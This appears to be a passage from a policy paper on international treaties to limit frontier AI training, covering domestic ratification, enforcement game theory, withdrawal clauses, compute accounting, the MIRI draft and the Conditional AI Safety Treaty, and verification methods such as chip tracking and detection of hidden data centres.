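|---|---|---|---|
| What the company needs | Report from an accredited assessor | Report from an approved auditor | Permit based on an assessment |
| Who chooses the assessors | Commission or national authorities | Commerce Department | A ministry |
| How the state stops an unassessed run | Commission order and fine | Court order and civil penalty | Ministry order and administrative penalty |
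| Where the company can appeal | EU courts | Federal courts | Administrative review, then Chinese courts |

In all three versions the threshold is the same, the duty applies before training starts, and someone other than the developer makes the assessment. A treaty could allow the differences shown in the table.

The clause has two gaps that matter more. It does not specify what happens if the assessor concludes that the run is dangerous. An American company could still lawfully start the run, because the statute requires only that an assessment exist, while a Chinese ministry could refuse the permit. The clause also does not specify whom the assessor must be independent of. A Chinese state institute may have no connection with a private developer, but if a state laboratory trains the model, the institute and the laboratory may answer to the same officials. The same doubt would arise if an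 American government laboratory assessed a run by another federal agency. Both gaps come from the wording of the clause, and the negotiators could close them by stating what follows from an adverse finding and requiring independence from whoever controls the run.

### Ratification and implementation at home

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 can block one even when all 100 attend. Neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s. In 2012 the Senate rejected a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, although 61 senators voted for it and 38 against. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997, but attached 28 conditions. A president can instead seek ordinary majorities in both houses, as with most trade agreements. A president could not put the assessment clause into effect alone, because it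 needs new legislation.

Conditions can remove much of a treaty's content. *Conditional Consent* describes how the United States joined human rights treaties with reservations and declarations that accommodated domestic concerns. According to Global Justice Center's *U.S. Aversion to International Human Rights Treaties*, a critical account by an advocacy group, Justice Department lawyers look for protections stricter than American law and draft a condition to limit each one before the Senate votes. If the Senate accepted the assessment clause only as far as existing US law went, the clause would impose no obligation, since no federal law requires an assessment before training. Congress can also override a treaty's domestic effect by passing a later statute, because American courts apply the more recent of the two when they conflict. The country would still be bound internationally.

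The division between federal and state power is a smaller obstacle. Treaties override inconsistent state law, and Congress can regulate an industry that operates across state lines. But Congress can't order California's officials to administer a federal scheme, so the federal government would need its own staff. The Supreme Court also reads statutes that implement treaties narrowly when they reach into matters that states normally handle. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the chemical weapons statute against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car. The Court held that the statute did not cover such a local crime, because Congress had not clearly said that it did. A three-month training run on 16,000 chips would be hard to call local, but the case gives Congress a reason to state plainly which state laws the federal rule replaces.

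The EU and its member states divide the power to make treaties. Only the EU can conclude an agreement that would affect its common rules, and an agreement on commercial training probably would, because the AI Act already covers the subject. But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and member states remain responsible for national security. A treaty that also covered military training would therefore probably need ratification by the EU and all 27 member states. The EU's trade agreement with Canada needed both, and in 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region, delayed the signing. Eight years later, several member states had still not ratified the agreement.

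Ratification would be easier in China, where the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides and is very unlikely to defy the party leadership. Enforcement is more doubtful, because Chinese regulators answer to the same leadership that wants national AI companies to succeed, and local officials have their own reasons to protect an important employer. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported pollution until the central government sent its own inspectors.

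A treaty could require technical competence, published criteria for assessors and some access for outsiders, but it could not realistically require China to have a regulator free of party control. China's civil nuclear sector is a partial precedent, since its regulators are part of the government and the International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects some facilities. However, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which facilities to offer for inspection, and a similar right would be a large loophole in a rule on AI training. American regulators are not fully independent of politics either. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House for review.

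### Interests and capacity

Legal tradition does not explain why some permanent members of the UN Security Council joined the International Criminal Court and others did not. Britain, a common-law state, and France, a civil-law state, both ratified the Rome Statute. The United States, also a common-law state, and Russia, also a civil-law state, signed but never ratified it, and China did not sign. The three states that stayed out have large armed forces that they use, or may want to use, without an outside prosecutor's scrutiny. Military interest does not fully explain the split either, since Britain and France also fight abroad.

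Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention also seems to depend more on states' interests than on their legal traditions. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties. Powell and Mitchell class Egypt as an Islamic-law state, Israel as mixed and North Korea as civil-law. Iran, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, whose legal systems also draw on Islamic law, have joined, but Egypt has long tied its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons. Interests affect compliance too. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, and the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine.

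Simmons provides some evidence that power and money alone do not explain states' commitments to treaties. Neighbours' commitments and having a left-leaning government predicted how fully a country committed to the civil rights covenant, but national income, dependence on aid and borrowing from the International Monetary Fund did not. However, a powerful state gives up little by joining that covenant compared with joining a court that could try its soldiers. A limit on AI training is closer to the court, because the states with the leading developers would give up the most.

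Legal institutions still matter, partly through their effect on those interests. Hill's finding implies that a government with effective courts has more reason to avoid a rule it does not want to follow, because it expects its own judges to enforce it. A reservation from such a government may therefore be a sign that it takes the duty seriously. A government with weak courts may commit itself to very little by signing without reservations.

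Capacity affects both acceptance and compliance. In the criminal court study, the estimated probability of ratification was 29% for states with the weakest rule of law and 45% for those with the strongest. Many of the governments that were slow to pass chemical weapons laws were small or poor, had no chemical weapons and had few legislative drafters. The United States, China and the EU have the staff to apply a rule on training if they want to. Staff shortages are more likely in countries that attract large data centres before they have regulators. A government that hosts 16,000 advanced chips but employs nobody able to judge an assessor's report could enact any of the three versions of the clause, but it could not apply them.

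## When does one state's weaker rule undermine another's?

One state's weaker rule undermines another's when the harm crosses borders and the laxer state gains by allowing it. A ceiling on training runs meets both conditions, but many other rules in a possible treaty do not. When both conditions hold, a government may break a rule that it wants everyone to keep, so a treaty needs a way to prevent violations.

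### Harm at home, coordination and races

Some harm stays in the state that permits it. If state A lets a developer overload the local grid with a data centre of 16,000 advanced chips, A's own residents lose power. State B may lose some business to A's cheaper sites, but its people are in no more danger than before. A treaty can therefore leave electricity, water and planning rules to each state.

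Other rules pose a coordination problem, in which states need a common rule but any of several would do. For example, if A counts later refinement towards a model's training compute and B does not, a developer has to keep two totals. Once A and B agree on a method, neither has much to gain by departing from it. But a method that ignores refinement favours developers who rely on it, so agreeing on a method may be harder than complying with it. Forms for incident reports pose a similar problem. Compliance is harder to secure for the duty to report incidents, because a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing accident.

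A race is different because each state gains by being laxer, whatever the others do. An assessment before training takes time, so if A waives it, A's developers get ahead, while B shares the danger from a model that escapes control or helps someone make a pathogen. A ceiling on training is the extreme case. Security for model weights fits the pattern only partly, because developers want to protect their own property but have less reason to pay for protecting foreigners from what a thief might do with the weights.

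A government's beliefs about the danger also matter. If it thought an unassessed training run was likely to harm its own people badly, it would require an assessment even if no other state did. Two governments can therefore disagree about whether they are in a race.

### A game with two states

Suppose A and B have both promised to require assessments before training. The table shows their payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

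| | B complies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| A skips | 12, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B complies, A gets 10 by complying and 12 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by complying and 4 by skipping. A does better by skipping in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and get 4 each, although they would each get 10 if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that a complying state restricts trade with one that skips, lowering the other state's payoff by *t*. A state that skips alone then gets 12 − *t*. If *t* is more than 2, this is less than the 10 it gets under mutual compliance, so neither state gains by skipping alone. But if both states skip, neither imposes the penalty. A state that then complied alone would fall from 4 to 1, so mutual skipping is also stable.

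*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reaches the same conclusion about climate change. Linking trade to a global public good, a benefit that every country enjoys whether or not it helped to pay, produces at best a coordination game.

The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A thinks B will comply with probability *p*, A does better by complying when *p* is greater than 3 ÷ (1 + *t*). If the penalty *t* is 3, A has to be more than 75% confident that B will comply, and if it is 5, more than 50%. A larger penalty lowers the confidence A needs, but never to zero.

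When more states are involved, whether an outsider joins a treaty depends on how many members it already has. Suppose a state gains 2 by staying out and loses 0.5 for each member that restricts trade with it. It stays out if there are three members, because it loses only 1.5, but joins if there are five, because it would lose 2.5. The next outsider then faces a loss of 3. This is why Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, stresses minimum participation. If a treaty takes effect only after enough states have ratified it, no government has to comply alone while waiting for others. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point of this kind in the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members.

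A simple count of ratifications would be a poor test for when an AI treaty should take effect, since fifty would mean little without the countries that train frontier models. The Paris Agreement required 55 parties that together produced 55% of emissions, and an AI treaty could set a similar condition for shares of advanced computing power. Naming the states that must ratify would ensure that the treaty included them, but any one of them could keep it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 such states and is still not in force because several have not ratified it.

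The penalty also has to be credible. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. Other governments may doubt that a state will restrict trade if the restriction would also hurt that state.

### Nordhaus's climate club

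In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus avoids this difficulty by choosing a penalty that benefits the states imposing it. He starts from the incentive to free-ride, or to enjoy other countries' emission cuts without making one's own. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide times its share of world output. If the damage is $25 and the country produces a tenth of world output, it charges its polluters $2.50, because other countries bear the rest of the harm.

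Members of Nordhaus's club would instead keep their domestic carbon price at or above a common target, using a tax, tradable permits or both, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four target prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. In each version he searched for a stable coalition, one that no group of regions could profitably leave or join.

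Without a tariff, no region joined at any target price. At $25 a ton, a 1% tariff left six regions outside, but a tariff of 2% or more brought every region in. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more secured over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, a 10% tariff still left some regions outside. A higher target price made joining much more expensive but did not increase what a given tariff cost outsiders.

Tariffs would encourage the United States to join the club mainly because it could levy them on the countries still outside. With a target of $25 and the other rich countries already in the club, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion a year with a 4% tariff. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from escaping the members' tariffs and $36.7 billion, or about 70%, comes from levying tariffs on the countries outside.

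In the two-state game, a reward like this could remove the bad outcome. If restricting trade with B earned A more than 3, A would get more than 4 by complying alone, so both states skipping would no longer be stable.

That assumption may hold for a small tariff on AI services or other imports, but it does not hold for chips. A state that refuses to sell chips loses the revenue, and its chipmakers may lose the customer permanently. If refusing to sell lowered A's payoff by 1 in the two-state game, A would get 0 instead of 1 from complying alone.

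Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments first amend trade law to permit the tariffs. An AI treaty that includes the United States and China could not rely on either assumption. He excludes payments between members too, because coalitions can break up over how to share the gains. If three countries agree to split gains of 300 equally, two of them can do better by taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80. An AI treaty that promised members chips or access to models would invite this kind of bargaining.

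Climate damage adds up, so a club that covers most emissions can prevent most of the avoidable harm. With AI, a single dangerous training run might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A club of 14 regions would achieve little if the fifteenth was training frontier models without restraint. Nordhaus leaves catastrophic thresholds out of his model and notes that they could make coalitions less stable.

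The conflict between national gain and shared harm carries over to AI, and so does Nordhaus's result for a carbon price of $100 a ton. If a government expects a lead in AI to bring decisive military or economic power, it would lose far more by giving up that lead than by facing a modest tariff. Nordhaus presents his results as an extended example, not a specific proposal, and he warns that a club could endanger the open trading system.

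### Do treaties need penalties?

Nordhaus assumes that governments calculate what they would gain by breaking an agreement. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) start from the opposite assumption, that states tend to keep the treaties they sign. Negotiation shapes a treaty to fit the parties' interests, and officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to keep recalculating its value. They argue that neither assumption can be proved in general. For example, it is not clear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

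Their approach, which became known as the managerial school, traces most breaches to ambiguous texts, weak administrations or social and economic changes that a government could not control. Its remedies are clearer rules, technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and openness about each party's actions. Chayes and Chayes regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also think a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. The chemical weapons action plan of 2003, which helped and pressed members to pass overdue laws, was a managerial remedy.

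The enforcement school replies that compliance may be high only because treaties require very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare governments to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time but makes no more mistakes in concerts than before, because it has switched to easier music. Its concerts therefore don't show that rehearsals are useless. The difficulty of the music corresponds to a treaty's depth, which is how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

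Deeper treaties need larger penalties because they make cheating more profitable. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement. A suspension of two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. Permanent suspension, the harshest penalty available, can protect a cut of no more than about 37%, because beyond that the immediate gain from cheating exceeds the later losses. The exact figures depend on the payoffs in the example, but the pattern would hold wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

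They find this pattern in arms control. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set elaborate limits but allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. The START treaty is harder for them to explain because it cut warheads by 40% without strong enforcement provisions. They attribute such cuts to the collapse of the Soviet system, which changed what both sides wanted.

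Each school can claim the oil-tanker rules as evidence. Until 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school emphasises the gain in transparency. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator around $20,000 a day. The inspections and detentions worked together, so the case does not show that either would have been enough alone.

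The managerial school has serious objections to heavier penalties. Retaliation can provoke further retaliation, and only powerful states can impose sanctions that hurt, which makes the sanctions look like bullying. Transparency can also deter cheating, because early discovery reduces what the cheat expects to gain. If A learns in the first week that B has started a forbidden three-month training run, A can start its own. Downs and colleagues would count A's response as enforcement, on the grounds that discovery deters cheating only if someone reacts to it.

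Neither school has decisive evidence. Downs and his co-authors choose their cases as counterexamples, not as a representative sample, and they accept that new technology, prices or ideas can produce deep cooperation without penalties. But their warning applies to AI. Leading developers already publish safety frameworks, so a treaty that required them to do so would probably have an excellent compliance record, but that record would be very little evidence of whether states would observe a ceiling on training.

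The acceptable level of compliance also differs between the two duties. A late safety framework is a problem officials can correct, but one forbidden training run could defeat the purpose of a ceiling. Even perfect compliance does not help if the rule is wrong. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A compute threshold that did not keep up with better algorithms could fail in the same way.

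### When would a leading state join?

Delayed penalties work only if the offender will still care about them when they take effect, and a state that expects to win a decisive advantage might not. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this case as part of a proposal to put security processors on AI chips. These processors could prove how the chips had been used or block forbidden uses.

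Their model has two powers that have agreed to restrict AI development. Each can keep the agreement or break it secretly, and discovery of a breach starts an unrestricted race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it, or a catastrophe that harms both sides, is worth 0. If *d* is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the first cheat's chance of winning if it does not, cheating does not pay as long as

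*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest values of 1.5 for *W* and 0.1 for *d*. With these values, the agreement is stable if the cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. Quick detection helps because it keeps that chance closer to 50%. If winning is worth 2 instead, the limit falls to 56%. A high enough risk of catastrophe makes cheating irrational even for a cheat who is sure to win. The paper gives the required risk as 1 ÷ *W*, but its own inequality yields 1 − 1 ÷ *W*, which is 33% when *W* is 1.5.

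The same test applies to joining, except that one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state with an 80% chance of winning could still have reason to join, given plausible values. But at the values they suggest it would not, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. The leader would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions worth at least 0.08. The state that is behind could offer that much, because its expected payoff from racing is only 0.27 and it would gain 0.73 from an agreement.

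These results depend heavily on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on the cheat's chance of winning would drop from 74% to about 68%. Nobody can measure any of these values well, and two governments may estimate them very differently. The model is most useful for showing what would have to change before a leading state signed. That state would have to see more danger in racing, expect a smaller lead or receive better terms.

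### Leaving the treaty or relaxing its limits

A leader that is unsure about those values may join more readily if it can withdraw later. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, international law normally allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under narrow conditions.

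Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies exit terms for a treaty in which China and the members of NATO cap training compute. He separates a termination condition, which ends the treaty, from a relaxation condition, which raises the cap when some test is met. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed specified how the parties would know they had solved the problem. These treaties mainly dealt with a member that wanted to leave early or let the agreement expire.

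| Treaty | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until at least the end of 1936 | Two years, ending the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many parties do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
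| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | No party has withdrawn |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three | The United States has withdrawn twice |

The table takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period from the treaty's text, though Finke gives six months. The nuclear, missile and biological weapons treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Each state judges for itself whether this has happened, so the condition does little to stop a government that has decided to leave.

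Finke recommends a five-year treaty term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the last year preparing to rush ahead. Progress in safety research would be a better measure, but experts may disagree about when there has been enough. If the test were an absence of AI accidents, anyone who wanted the cap to stay could cause one.

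Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He has in mind a non-member that obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could withdraw before the newcomer was ready. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out any withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

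This reasoning is about protecting members from outsiders, but a notice period also has to protect members from one another. Suppose a treaty's cap is below the example run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a state gives notice on 1 January. It could prepare its chips and data during the notice period, start the run on 1 May and have a finished model by about 1 August. The other members would have seven months to respond, if the state did not start early. A faster cluster or a better algorithm would shorten that time, so a notice period tied to construction speeds might soon be out of date.

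Exit rights make it safer to join an agreement but less safe to rely on its other members. In the two-state game, suppose A sees a 70% chance that an outsider will catch up and make compliance worthless to A. If A can't leave, joining is worth an average of 3, less than the 4 it gets when both states skip. If it can leave and fall back to 4, joining is worth 5.8. But if A leaves without warning, B complies alone and gets 1. Requiring notice gives B time to stop as well and get 4, but a longer notice period also makes the exit less useful to A in an emergency.

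The conflict grows with the depth of the treaty. A state gains very little by leaving an agreement on incident reports, so an easy exit would do little harm. Under a strict ceiling, a hesitant state has more to gain by leaving, and its exit would endanger the others. Downs and colleagues raise a similar possibility about membership. They suggest that a smaller group of reliable states might agree on stricter rules, but do not claim to know whether states face that choice in practice. For AI, even a small group would have to include every state able to train a frontier model, even if the others considered some of them unreliable.

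Trade penalties make the problem harder. If a state can escape them by withdrawing lawfully, the state that skips alone in the game gets 12 again, and mutual compliance is no longer stable. If the penalties still apply after withdrawal, the right to withdraw is worth much less, and fewer governments may join. Members could ease this conflict by agreeing to suspend a ceiling together once they confirm that an outsider is about to exceed it. That would deal with the emergency Finke describes without giving any single member a head start.

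## Which terms must be identical for compliance to be checked?

The terms that define what inspectors measure must be identical. They include what counts as a training run, which operations count towards its total and how many chips make a cluster. If the treaty relies on tests of dangerous abilities, the testing methods must match too. Penalties and agencies can differ, as they did in the EU, American and Chinese versions of the assessment clause, without changing which runs are unlawful. But if state A leaves out operations that state B counts, A may consider a run lawful and B may consider it a breach. An inspection would not settle the dispute, because the two governments already agree on the facts.

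The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the two countries did not agree on how to calculate a test's yield from its seismic waves. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, while many seismologists attributed the apparent violations to a faulty conversion from seismic waves to yield. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides negotiated a new protocol on measurement.

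### Counting a training run

Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The example run uses half of that, 5 × 10^25. The developer then trains the same model further, fine-tuning it on a smaller set of chosen examples and using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on tasks. If this later stage takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The model is over the limit if the later stage counts, as it does under California's law, and well under it if only the initial training counts.

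Reinforcement learning needs a further rule on whether generation counts, because the model has to generate many attempts before the developer can train it on the useful ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the developer trains on a quarter of the generated tokens, each generated token requires two operations per parameter for generation and an average of 1.5 for training. Generation then makes up 57% of the stage's compute, or about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a treaty counted reinforcement learning but left out generation, the model's total would be 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, again below the limit.

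*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, expressly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer might try to reduce its total by counting every two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation. Under the paper's rule, the total is the higher of the raw and converted counts.

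The draft limits each later run on an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, but its training article does not state whether several such runs count as one. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be within the limit but together come to nine times it. Inspectors could refuse them, because the draft requires approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP, but they would have no agreed rule to cite. A treaty could close this gap by counting all the compute used to train a model, so that when a developer in B refines a model from A, the compute already used in A counts toward the total.

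### The MIRI draft and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They believe that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) would threaten human survival if anyone built it with present methods. Their November 2025 draft would stop progress towards it until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

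| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The example run is 50 times the size at which the prohibition starts. That limit is so low that between 50 and 100 models already in use had exceeded it by mid-2025. The draft would not ban these models, many of which anyone can download, but it would limit further training of them. It also allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

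The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A count of physical chips would mislead inspectors, because 16,000 chips at half this speed amount to only 8,000 H100s. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work together on the same task. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

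In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running efficiently, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. The cluster limit therefore helps enforce the training limit, and the parties have to agree on both. If one state allowed unmonitored clusters of 160 H100s, their owners could reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks.

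In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a more permissive design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Training above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The example run could go ahead if the auditors were satisfied. The proposal leaves the best threshold, and the best way to calculate it, to further research.

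Governments would probably find the conditional treaty easier to accept than the MIRI draft, but compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors under the MIRI draft mainly have to establish how much compute a training run used. The conditional treaty also requires institutes in different countries to reach compatible judgments about risk, and they need comparable tests to do so.

### Comparing tests of dangerous capabilities

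Small choices in how a test is run can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model completes each task in a set of dangerous tasks in 10% of its attempts, and a treaty requires a pause if it succeeds on more than half of them. An institute that allows one attempt per task will correctly report 10%, and no pause is required. An institute that allows ten attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, will report about 65%, which is also correct but triggers the pause.

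Institutes could not always resolve such a difference by testing each other's models. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, because these tests require security clearance and deep model access. Other institutes would then have to accept its results, so the treaty would need to fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the scoring method.

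The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each ran its own tests, so the exercises showed that two governments can examine the same model, but not that they would get the same score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes examined comparability more directly in November 2024, when experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1. They reported that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could affect the results.

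Singapore's institute later led a test of two models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The participants found that automated grading varied in how reliable it was compared with human review. They recommended adapting translations to local culture and giving human graders clearer guidelines. If a treaty fixed the English questions but left translation and grading to each state, states could still get different results.

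China did not belong to the network, so none of these exercises tested whether Chinese and American institutes would get comparable results. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, thought that like-minded countries were best placed to set testing standards and safety thresholds. For cooperation between the United States and China, she recommended process standards, such as incident response plans. Her reasoning favours using the amount of compute, rather than a test score, as the trigger for a US–China agreement, at least at first. Agreeing a common test through the established route would also be slow, because the main international standards bodies typically revise their standards every five years.

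### What each verification method can show

Verification, the means by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping the agreement, would have to combine several methods.

| Method | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips went | Misses chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | Reveals little about what the chips compute |
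| Electricity records | A large, steady load | Some factories and cryptocurrency mines have a similar load |
| Inspectors and cameras | That declared chips are present, or switched off | No evidence about undeclared sites |
| Power and network measurements on site | Whether the chips are probably training a model or serving users | Indirect evidence |
| Mechanisms built into chips | What a chip has done, in some designs with limits on its use | Chips already in use have limited security |
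| Rerunning part of a declared run | Whether the developer described that part truthfully | Works only for declared runs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Depends on people's willingness to talk |

An inspector would usually rerun only a sample of the training. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the code and data. The inspector picks an interval, repeats the training from the copy at its start and checks that the result closely matches the copy at its end. Suppose the developer divides the example run into 1,000 equal intervals and gives a false description of 50. An inspector who repeats 50 intervals at random has about a 93% chance of catching at least one false description, using 5% of the original compute. If only one interval is falsely described, the chance falls to 5%.

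On-chip mechanisms could make inspections less intrusive, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Their draft therefore starts with on-site inspectors. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. This rule is crude but effective, because confirming that a chip is off is much easier than identifying what it is computing.

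### The enforcement breaking point

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden sites. It defines an enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure such as the size of a site, at which a policy stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten find no such point for monitored sites, because inspectors can always shut a site down as a last resort. They also consider new chips traceable, because very few companies can make the most advanced components. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first.

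The table combines their assessment of detection with the speed assumed for the example run, 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip.

| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to complete the example run | Detection if nobody conceals the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2 weeks | Likely |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 5 months | Mostly likely |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 4 years | Doubtful |
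| 100 | 10 months | 40 years | Unlikely |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. In one open-source project, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out in electricity records, because there are many more of them. An earlier survey estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts.

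Sales records can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They would not rule out a state hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

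The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues make similar estimates, however, and say it is unclear whether a site with 1,000 chips could be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which could matter more if training came to need less compute.

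On these estimates, a high ceiling is much easier to verify than a low one. A hidden site of 1,000 H100s could break the MIRI limit in a month, and inspectors might never find it. A site ten times as large would have to run for nearly ten months to break a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. But a higher ceiling also permits more capable models, and the proposals differ on how much capability is safe. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. The prohibitions in those four start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

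### Why a fixed threshold ages

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in just over four years, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no approval.

The data centre needed to train a given model also shrinks. If training a model now takes 10,000 chips, about 1,100 could do it in the same time two years later. Satellites could probably find the larger site but might miss the smaller one. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

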